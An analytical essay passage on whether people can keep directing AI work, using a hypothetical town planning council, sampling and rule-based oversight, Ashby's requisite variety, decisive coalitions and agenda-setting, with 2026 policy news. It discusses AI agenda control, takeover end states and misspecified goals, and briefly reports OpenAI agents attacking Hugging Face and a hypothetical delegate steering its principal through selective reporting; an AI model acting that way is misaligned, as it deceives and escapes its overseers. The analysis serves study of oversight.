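People do not yet seem to set the direction and leave the details to AI. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They gave the colleague a general goal and room to explore, which the paper compares to a compass. They gave the AI system rigid, exhaustive instructions, like railway tracks, because they expected it to take requests literally and miss the point. But when they described an ideal AI collaborator, they wanted one that would examine their goals, find ambiguities and push back. The paper suggests that AI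 systems should make rough drafts early to help people discover what they want.

The study was small, all of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, and nobody carried out the instructions. It therefore records what experienced users expect of AI, but cannot show which kind of instruction works better. Still, if users generally feel they must settle every detail before an AI system starts, they are committing themselves when, according to Dewey, they know least about what they want.

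People reviewing a draft may also miss choices made in producing it, a limit that Dewey would have recognised. Someone drawing a road by hand has to decide whether to bend it around an old oak. An AI system may simply remove the oak, and the councillors who look at the finished plan will see a straight road with no sign that there was a choice. The weaker premise therefore holds only if the system asks people about the choices they would care about. Deciding which choices to raise is a matter of agenda control, and it requires someone to have noticed that the town cares about trees.

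### How much time direction takes

Licklider's diary makes the second premise easy to believe, and so does the planning office, where planners used to spend 80 hours on each plan and now spend four hours checking one. But the total time needed for checking also depends on the number of plans. If a proper check takes four hours and a faster version of the AI system raises the office's output to 20,000 plans a year, checking them all would take 80,000 hours, while the five planners would still have only 8,000 between them.

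| Plans a year | Time available for each plan | Hours needed to check every plan | Share the planners can check properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 hours | 400 | All |
| 2,000 | 4 hours | 8,000 | All |
| 20,000 | 24 minutes | 80,000 | 10% |

People would need 1.6 million hours to draw 20,000 plans at 80 hours each, so checking takes only a twentieth as long as drawing. But it still takes ten times as many hours as the planners have. The council would have to employ 50 planners to keep up, and 500 if the next version of the system drew 200,000 plans, so directing all of the work can become impossible even when directing each piece takes little time.

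The planners could check a random sample of 2,000 plans. If 1% of the 20,000 plans were seriously flawed, they would expect to find about 20 of the 200 bad ones, assuming they never missed a flaw. They could then estimate fairly well how often the system went wrong, and have it changed or switched off. But about 180 bad plans would still go ahead, and if a single plan that year would flood a school, there would be a one in ten chance that they had checked it. Sampling lets people direct how the system behaves in general, which is worth having, but it gives them very little control over any particular plan.

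A better reply in defense of the division view is that people can direct by setting rules. A rule against building on the flood meadow takes no longer to write for 20,000 plans than for one, and software can check whether every plan complies. The amount of work in directing then depends on how many rules the town needs, which may hardly change as the number of plans grows.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained why a few rules may still not be enough. His law of requisite variety compares the number of things that can go wrong with the number of responses available. Suppose twelve kinds of problem can arise in a plan, the council has three possible responses, and a given response produces a different result for each problem. However the council matches responses to problems, at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results remain possible. To get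 the same result every time, it needs twelve responses. A council that can only approve or reject has two responses, which leaves at least six possible results.

People can escape this in two ways. The first is to have aims that many results would satisfy. If the council would be content with any of the four results, its three responses may be enough. The heir has such an aim when she asks for the woods to survive and lets her steward choose which trees to thin. The second is to let the delegate supply the variety. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees does not have to respond to each gust of wind, because the heating does. She only has to act if the heating fails or she wants a different temperature.

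The second premise is therefore true when aims are broad and the machine can be trusted with the details. Chin and colleagues add that a system needs enough variety in time as well as in strength. A heating system fails if it is too weak for a blizzard or if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Wiener's slow driver also fails on timing, because he makes the right response too late.

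This premise depends heavily on trust in the machine, because people who don't trust it spend their time supervising it. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues gave the AI system all the instructions written for the human colleague, then also told it to report daily on five points and ask questions immediately whenever it was uncertain. Reading those reports takes time. Looser instructions would save that time but leave more of the choices to the system.

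### Telling whether the aim was met

The division view is most convincing in the few fields where people can check a result with very little effort. A mathematician can have a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how long it is or whether an unreliable AI system wrote it. She still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what she meant, because a proof about even numbers may not hold for all whole numbers. But reading the statement is usually far less work than following the proof.

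Some of the town's aims are nearly as easy to check. Software takes seconds to measure the walk from each home to the station or the height of each floor above the flood line. It can't measure whether children will play in the street or families will want to stay, and people may have to wait twenty years to find out. When a plan includes both kinds of aim, people may be tempted to judge it by the part that is easy to measure.

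Wiener gave two examples of what can happen when people give a machine the wrong purpose. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, even if every bottle is perfect. And if the military trained a machine on war games whose scoring did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

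Most work falls between the proof and the pleasant street. An experienced planner can see that a lorry will not be able to turn at a junction, but someone who has never designed a junction may not. In such cases the third premise depends on skill, and therefore on whether people keep their skills when they stop doing the work. A second AI system could help by listing a plan's weak points, since judging whether a lorry can make a given turn is easier than thinking to check. The planners would still have to look occasionally for problems that neither system had listed, because two systems trained on similar drawings may well miss the same things.

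The council could also make its less measurable aims easier to check by building in stages. If it builds 30 of the 220 homes, waits two years and talks to the people who live in them, it can change the design of the other 190. This gives up part of the speed that made the AI system attractive, but it lets residents judge from experience whether the design meets those aims, which nobody can tell from a drawing.

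### Aims that change with the means

Machines will almost certainly change what people want to do, so the fourth premise is false if it means that aims stay exactly the same, but this need not worry anyone. Licklider admitted that his choice of problems had depended to an embarrassing extent on "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability." The tedium of plotting was shaping his aims before he had a computer to help. With a machine to do the plotting, he could have chosen problems because they interested him, and his new aims would have been more his own.

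Chin and colleagues describe the same effect with money. As people grow richer, they can overcome more obstacles, and they start to want things they would never have considered before. A town that could once afford plans only for its main roads may begin to care about every footpath.

The change is more troubling when people adopt an aim because it suits the machine, as in Winner's example of reverse adaptation. Wiener saw a related danger in slavery. He thought it contradictory as well as cruel, because masters wanted slaves who were both intelligent and completely obedient, and he believed that these qualities do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated less intelligent Roman masters. The heir's steward could dominate her without disobeying any instruction. If he tells her about the failing farms but not the thriving ones, she may come to want to sell the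 land, and he can then carry out her wishes exactly.

People who deny that AI has any agency should still take the risk of losing direction seriously. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI is a tool that people should keep firmly under their own purposes, but she warns that they may come to depend on the logic built into their tools as well as on the tools themselves. Just as someone who owns only a hammer will tend to look for jobs that need one, people who rely on AI may choose work that suits it, even if AI has no aims of its own.

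The division view needs only a weaker fourth premise, that people can notice when their aims have changed and reject the changes they don't like. Which aims disappear can be a sign of trouble. Suppose the council once wanted short walks, dry homes, quiet streets and a sense of neighbourhood, and five years later its documents mention only short walks and dry homes. The councillors may have decided after careful thought that quiet mattered less than they had believed. But the two remaining aims are also the ones the system measures well, so someone should ask whether the councillors meant to drop the others.

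### Control at different levels

Chin and colleagues offer a way to combine these weaker premises. They define control as setting plausible goals and reliably achieving them, and they exclude goals that would happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the draw, because she could not have relied on winning. They think control has four aspects, which the table applies to the council.

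| Aspect of control | What it requires | How the council could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing attainable goals, and dropping those that fail or no longer matter | It keeps asking for 300 homes after the employers have left town |
| A working control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening, over and over | Its reports on traffic arrive a year late |
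| Requisite variety | Enough different responses, fast enough, for the problems that arise | It can only approve or reject |
| Goal alignment | Delegates whose goals serve the council's goals where the two meet | The system maximises the number of homes and leaves out the school |

The second row includes the requirement that whoever makes the decisions has a good model of the thing they are trying to influence, because otherwise they can't predict what an intervention will do. For the third row, the researchers distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A council, for example, may have many legal powers over its planning system but only ever use one of them.

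Goals also come at different levels. The highest are ideals, such as a town where children can afford to stay when they grow up. Strategic goals (more homes for young families) come next, followed by tactical ones (220 homes near the station) and operational ones (the height of a kerb). In the researchers' example, a delivery company sets routes and schedules but leaves the driving to its drivers. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver also wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises in his own time.

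People may even need to give up control of details to keep control of their larger aims. A driver with no discretion cannot cope with a closed road, though one with unlimited discretion has more ways to depart from the company's goals. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people can lose control of their larger aims by holding on too tightly to the details. This supports the division view, because a council that insisted on approving every kerb would have no time left to consider the town's purpose.

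But whether a decision is a detail depends on who is looking. The height of a kerb is an operational detail to the council, but it may determine whether a resident in a wheelchair can leave her street. Small decisions also add up. If the system widens each road slightly for a good local reason, the town may end up built around cars without any councillor having chosen that. The council therefore has to look at the combined effect of the details, even if it leaves each one to the system.

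People can also lose control even when their own machines work perfectly. Chin and colleagues give the example of AI-generated fake evidence swamping the courts. In Ashby's terms, the machines have added to the variety of problems without taking over any decisions. If developers used AI to send the council 5,000 detailed objections to each plan, the planners could spend all their hours answering them and have none left for setting direction.

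One weakness of the account as a test of agency is that its short definition leaves out where goals come from. A person who always wants whatever her machine is about to provide would satisfy it, because she sets attainable goals and reliably achieves them. The researchers do treat it as a threat to control when AI leads people to swap productive goals for unproductive ones, but anyone who uses the definition to measure agency has to check the origin of the goals separately.

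### Capability without aims

Much of the trouble in keeping direction comes from machines that pursue goals in ways nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid this by building very capable AI that pursues no goals in the world, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the data it was given, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Unlike present AI agents, which learn to act to achieve goals, this system would be trained only to explain and predict.

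The town's housing system carries out an instruction to find room for 300 homes. A Scientist AI would instead answer questions such as how likely homes on a given field are to flood within fifty years. The councillors could ask it to explain an answer and then to justify each step of the explanation, as scientists do when they review each other's work. They would have to decide for themselves what to build.

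Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may help her win it. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect. They say it could help human scientists, help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was higher than people were willing to accept.

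Such a system would be designed to fit Samuel's description of a machine without a will. It would have no aims to replace people's own, which would remove one threat to human direction. Its explanations might also make results easier to check. But the proposal is a research plan, and its supporters would still have to show that a system this capable can be kept from developing goals, and that companies would choose it when their customers want work done as well as questions answered.

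AI without aims would also leave much of the division view's problem unsolved. Someone would still have to think of the right questions, and a council that never asked about the allotments would get good answers only about other things. People would also have to choose how much risk the guardrail should allow. And councillors who always built on whichever field scored best would have handed the choice to the machine, even though it had no aims of its own. Such AI makes it easier for people to keep the direction, but they still have to work out their own aims.

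### Who directs AI-assisted research

Some AI companies want AI systems to do much of their research. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Interns usually work on questions someone else has chosen, so the first goal is close to the division Licklider proposed. Researchers often choose their own questions, so meeting the second might mean giving up part of that division.

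It would be hard to tell whether people were still directing such work by counting how often they intervened. Suppose a laboratory finds that people had to intervene in half of the tasks its agents completed. They were evidently following the work closely enough to correct it, as direction requires, but they could not yet leave the system alone. If the figure fell to 5% a year later, the system might have improved, or its supervisors might have stopped looking. The same doubt arises about a council that rejects no plans.

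The laboratory might also calculate that AI agents do a quarter of its research. That figure would measure the agents' participation, but people could still choose every question and judge every answer.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which covers the company's customers, raises a similar problem. In September 2025 it classed 39% of conversations with Claude as "directive", meaning that the user hands over a whole task with little discussion, up from 27% about eight months earlier. In the January 2026 edition, working through a task with Claude was again more common than handing one over. Neither pattern shows who is directing the work. A user who gives one clear instruction and reads the result carefully may direct it more than one who chats for an hour and accepts whatever comes out. The conversations also don't show what users did with the results afterwards.

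It would help if companies recorded why people intervened. A researcher who stops an agent because its code has a bug is helping it reach the aim it already had. If she stops it because she has concluded from its early results that the question was a poor one, she is doing what Dewey described and directing the research. If the first kind of intervention became rare in a laboratory while the second stayed common, that would be good evidence for the division view. If both disappeared together, the people there might only be watching the agents work.

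The third premise needs a different test. Someone could plant errors in research done by AI agents, then show it to people who had worked on similar problems themselves and to people who had only supervised agents. If both groups caught about the same number of errors, that would suggest people can direct research without doing any. If the first group caught far more, people might be able to keep directing research only as long as some of them still did it themselves.

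## Which people hold the direction

Suppose the council's AI system does all the planning, and only the mayor and one veteran planner can still tell a good plan from a bad one. If those two direct the work, people still hold the direction, as supporters of the division view say they can. But the other residents have no more say than they would if the system made all the decisions.

Politicians who call for human control of AI often don't say which humans they mean. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a late 2026 statement from 10 Downing Street, British prime minister Andy Burnham asks nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A dictator whose AI system obeyed him perfectly would meet that standard. Burnham also says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which is a much stronger demand because it specifies which people should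 be in charge.

### Groups that can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure who is in charge. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

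One account describes three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. In agenda control, people keep all the votes, but AI systems shape which options they vote on.

A committee of five councillors shows how the measures work. It approves plans by majority vote, so any three members who agree can win. The committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. Suppose the council replaces councillors one at a time with AI systems that each have a full vote.

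| Seats held by AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-machine coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI systems on the five-seat committee, people hold three seats and can win without a machine's vote only if all three agree. With three AI systems, people need at least one machine's vote to win, while the machines can win on their own. The largest drop in all-human coalitions comes with the first replacement, which removes six, but people lose their majority with the third, which removes only one.

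The table treats each AI system as a separate member with its own opinions. If the two systems run on the same model and always vote together, they decide every question on which the three people disagree, because they can give either side a majority. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises this problem on a larger scale. It predicts that a few companies and models will dominate at first, so a handful of people may in effect make decisions that millions used to make separately.

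Councils can also concentrate decisions without giving any machine a vote. Suppose AI makes the committee's work so easy that the council cuts it from five members to three, and then leaves everything to the mayor. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three to one. The share of humans in them stays at 100%, so only their size and number show that four people have lost their say.

### Who chooses the options

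Whoever sets the order of votes can fully control the outcome, even when people cast every vote. Suppose three councillors have to choose between building homes on the old bus depot (A), the allotments (B) or a field beside the school (C). Amir prefers A to B and B to C. Beth's order is B, C, A, and Carol's is C, A, B. They first vote between two of the sites, then between the winner and the third.

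Amir and Carol prefer the depot to the allotments, Amir and Beth prefer the allotments to the field, and Beth and Carol prefer the field to the depot. Each site therefore wins one two-way vote and loses the other, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
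| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whichever site enters the voting last wins. If the council's AI system sets the order of the votes, it can get any of the three sites chosen, even though it has no vote and each councillor votes as they wish.

The councillors could vote strategically. If C enters last, Amir can see that voting for A in the first round will lead to C, his least favourite. He might vote for B instead, and B would then beat C. But a system that accounted for this could still choose the winner by changing the order. If all three councillors plan ahead, putting C last leads to B, putting A last leads to C, and putting B last leads to A.

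The system would lose this power if a majority preferred the depot to each of the other sites and everyone voted sincerely, because the depot would then win in any order. The council could also draw lots for the order instead of letting the system set it.

Leaving options out is harder to guard against. All three councillors might prefer a fourth site, a disused quarry, but they cannot vote for it if the system never lists it, and the council's minutes would record a free vote between the other three. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know what the AI had excluded.

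Every committee needs somebody to narrow its options, and clerks and party leaders did this long before AI. A system that cut 2,000 possible sites to three might serve the councillors well if they had told it what they cared about. They would keep more of the direction if they could see a sample of the rejected sites and add any of them to the list. A second system from a different supplier might find sites the first one missed.

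Counting human votes would not reveal any of this, because the minimal coalitions are the same three pairs of people no matter who sets the agenda. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want new tests to measure whether AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people, as well as whether they reduce the number of people who decide. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles.

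### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices." The town would be in this state if one AI system settled everything there. Lost skills and the cost of removing AI systems would be obstacles to recovery, and Boudreaux adds that the machines would also have to agree to give power back.

The definition also seems to fit a very different town, where the council may act only if all 40,000 citizens agree. No smaller group can settle anything, so the only minimal coalition is the whole town, and it is decisive for every choice. But nobody in this town has lost their vote to a machine or can be overruled.

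One could reply that each citizen can block any change, and so is decisive for keeping things as they are. The town would then have 40,000 one-person decisive coalitions for that purpose and would be nowhere near the end state. This reply works only if a veto counts as decisive. Social choice theorists often distinguish having a veto from being decisive, because someone who can stop a road may still be unable to get one built. Under that distinction, the unanimous town does meet the definition, and so does a town where the mayor decides alone.

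| Who has to agree | Minimal coalitions | Members | Humans among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 1 | 40,000 | All |
| The mayor | 1 | 1 | All |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | None |

The number of coalitions is the same in all three towns, so it cannot distinguish rule by everyone from rule by one. Someone monitoring a real institution would also have to use the measures of size and composition. Even then, the figures would not show whether the citizens could realistically change the rule.

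Requiring unanimity can leave a group with very little control over its direction, since one holdout can keep everyone else in an arrangement they hate. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could stop the parliament, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

### Power over nature and power over people

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that new technology always gives some people power over others. He described what we call humanity's power over nature as "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument." His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. A passenger can fly only if the people who own the planes and sell the tickets let him, and the same people can drop bombs on him. A council that depends on its AI supplier's goodwill is in much the same position as the passenger.

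Lewis did not think that public ownership would solve the problem, because it would replace the power of owners with the power of one nation over others, of majorities over minorities, and in practice of governments over their people. He also thought that a generation able to shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, however many machines they inherited. He most feared a small group of "Conditioners" who could decide what everyone after them would want.

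His account fits some technologies much better than others. Nobody can remotely switch off a bicycle, and a rider who can mend it depends on very few people. A vaccine protects a child without giving its maker power over her. An AI model that people can download and run themselves may be more like the bicycle, although somebody else still chose how to train it. The power a technology gives some people over others therefore depends on who can withhold it and whether users have an alternative.

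In the abstract of his 2024 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, the economist Daron Acemoglu treats people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives as a fundamental value. He describes two threats to it: the habit of valuing only the analytical skill that people get through college, and digital technology that sidelines people. He thinks the two reinforce each other and have together widened the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. He expects AI to widen these gaps further if companies concentrate on excessive automation and limit what people decide for themselves, but he thinks a different kind of AI could strengthen human agency.

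In the town, the planners who check drawings might keep some influence while the clerks who used to file them lose theirs. An average would hide this, because the town could become more capable, and its people could even review more decisions carefully, while one class of residents had less say. But AI that matches graduates at analysis could also reduce the advantage of a degree. Acemoglu's argument does not show which effect will be larger.

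Others worry about a much smaller group than graduates. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying that power once shifted among countries but is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Most people would then lose direction even if every machine obeyed its owner. They could easily mistake this for a transfer of direction to machines, because anyone refused a loan or a home by an AI system would deal only with the machine.

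### When bargaining becomes cheap

Cheap AI might instead give more agency to people who have had little of it. A rich landowner can already hire lawyers, planners and lobbyists, so an AI system that does their work adds less to his power than to the power of a tenant who could never afford them. Benedetta Giovanola argues that AI could lower the barriers to taking part in public life and make political voice more equal, depending on how people design and govern it.

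In "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to disputes between neighbours, companies and whole communities. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by striking a deal, if bargaining takes little enough time and money. It usually takes too much when many people are involved. Krier thinks AI agents could make such deals practical by negotiating on each person's behalf, so that people could settle more disputes themselves and leave fewer to a central authority.

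Suppose a developer plans an access road past 200 houses. Moving the road would cost him £6,000, and each household would pay £50 to have it moved, or £10,000 in all. A deal could leave everyone better off, with a total gain of £4,000. But if reaching an agreement takes £40 worth of each household's time, negotiating would cost £8,000, so nobody does it. If AI agents could do the same work for £1 a household, they would cost £200, and the residents and the developer could share a gain of £3,800.

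The residents would then have shaped their street for their own reasons, without waiting for the council. But suppose they are poorer and can afford only £20 each. Together they have £4,000, which is less than the cost of moving the road, so the road goes past their houses however well their agents negotiate. If they had a legal right to a quiet street, the developer would have to buy their consent or move the road, and moving it would be cheaper if they asked for more than £30 each. Easier bargaining therefore gives most to people who already have money or rights to bargain with, and someone has to decide who gets those rights.

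AI could also give people a larger part in that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature in which millions of AI proxies debate and vote, each trained on one citizen's beliefs and preferences. Each proxy would ask its citizen directly about the issues she cares about most. The article also describes research on "generative social choice", in which AI systems learn people's policy preferences and use them to write proposals that large majorities could support.

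A resident who has never had time for council meetings could gain a real say this way. She would also depend on the proxy to identify which issues matter to her, and on somebody's system to write the proposals. If one company supplied all 40,000 proxies and the software that drafts the proposals, it would have more control over the agenda than any town clerk has had.

So far there is more evidence that AI helps people with their own affairs than that it gives them power over shared ones. Boudreaux himself says his agency has grown because he can now build apps and simulations, and Beacock and colleagues found that structural gains were the rarest kind among daily users. Someone who can use AI to challenge a wrong bill in ten minutes has gained something valuable but may still have no influence over how the company sets its prices.

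### When each company can choose but the group cannot

Spreading direction among more people would not guarantee that they could exercise it collectively. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes between some people imposing their will on others and humanity losing its ability to steer. The second can happen without the first, as in Giddens's chessboard model, where households produce segregation through their separate moves even though none of them chose it.

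Competition between AI companies may be a case of this. Suppose two companies can each develop AI at a careful pace or race ahead. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for the first company. The second company's scores are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other company is careful | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| The first company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| The first company races | 4 | 2 |

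Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each scores 2, though each would have scored 3 had both been careful. Each company's managers set its aims, understand the results and can change its course. But neither group alone can choose the outcome that both prefer, and the companies have no joint body that can choose it for them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* in trend. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do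 the same. This fits the table, since a company needs other companies to coordinate its pace but not to admit evaluators.

Governments were reluctant to do the coordinating. A European Commission spokesman said companies had to prove their services safe and that the Commission would not hold one-to-one talks with Anthropic about pacing, according to *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. Germany's digital ministry told the news agency AFP that stopping AI development in Europe was not a viable path, though Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt. President Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

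Companies have nevertheless paused training on their own. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. They are easier to explain if racing also harms the company that races. Suppose a racing company loses 2 points to incidents, through lost trust, repairs and lawsuits. Racing then scores 2 if the other company is careful and 0 if it isn't, so being careful is better in both cases. If so, companies would be much more willing to pause over dangers to themselves than over harms to everyone else, such as the slow loss of people's leverage. A pause after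 an incident is therefore weak evidence that companies could stop together to prevent harms to others.

Companies may also exaggerate how helpless they are. "We would slow down if the others did" is a convenient position for a firm that earns more by continuing, and a leading firm might welcome rules that stop rivals from catching up. That claim would be easier to believe if the firm supported a binding rule that would cost it money. Amodei moved in that direction in a second essay in November. His proposed principles for legislation included independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

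Ordinary users can also produce a result that none of them chose. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of each person's own situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn. The MIT Stone Center explains that AI agents that give accurate personal advice give people less reason to make that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, the community may not be able to sustain it.

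Each person in this model is right to take the advice, because her own studying would make almost no difference to what everyone knows. The result is theoretical, comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and does not show whether real communities are in this situation. But in the model, better individual judgement would not prevent the loss of shared knowledge. The community would have to support learning together, for example by paying some people to keep doing research that an AI could do for them.

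### Human seats, independent checks and public choices

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider participation thresholds, which require a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the committee of five, the council could require every winning coalition to include at least two people. Seven of the ten minimal coalitions would meet this requirement if AI systems held two seats, but only three would if they held three. The AI systems could no longer approve a road without the support of at least two people.

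A rule that required a human in every decision would be easy to check and would give people a veto over anything the machines proposed. The council could still reduce its human members to two, so the rule would need to set a minimum number of human seats as well. It also wouldn't give those two people time to think. The hypothetical housing clerk in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) would satisfy the rule. She oversees a tool that ranks applicants and may move any name, but she has forty minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out.

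In the clerk's case, such a rule gives the office someone to blame if a ranking is unfair, and it gives the clerk a little power. The applicants still have no way to tell her facts that the ranking omits. To help them, a threshold would have to require more than a human presence, such as a right to be heard by someone with the time and authority to change the result.

DG Humana, an American nonprofit, raised this case in response to advice to the European Commission. On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, through the Ethics Advice Mechanism. They argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. In their view, lower-risk uses of AI may spread quickly, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective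 safeguards. They also want Europe to enforce its existing AI law, monitor incidents and near misses, and become able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them.

The emphasis on reversibility is sensible. Independent evaluation would also help, since a government that relies on a company's own tests can hardly overrule the company. The Associated Press puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. If Europe depended less on foreign companies, European institutions would hold more of the direction, but residents would share in it only as far as they could influence those institutions. Lewis's point about nations and their governments applies here.

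An international agreement could address the race between companies, if enough of them joined. In November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not when BetaKit reported on it, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Like the two companies above, signatories still have to worry that a rival will race.

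*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes giving the public a say in how AI systems behave. It points out that people make collective decisions throughout the development of an AI model, and suggests judging their methods by the standards of social choice theory, such as counting each voter equally. If the town chose its planning system's priorities by survey, the council could test this by swapping a landowner's answers with a tenant's and checking that the result stayed the same.

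Amir, Beth and Carol would disagree under any voting method, so somebody would still have to choose the method and the questions. The residents could keep some of that choice. If any 200 of them could put a site on the committee's list, the councillors would have to vote on that site even if the AI system ranked it last and argued against it.
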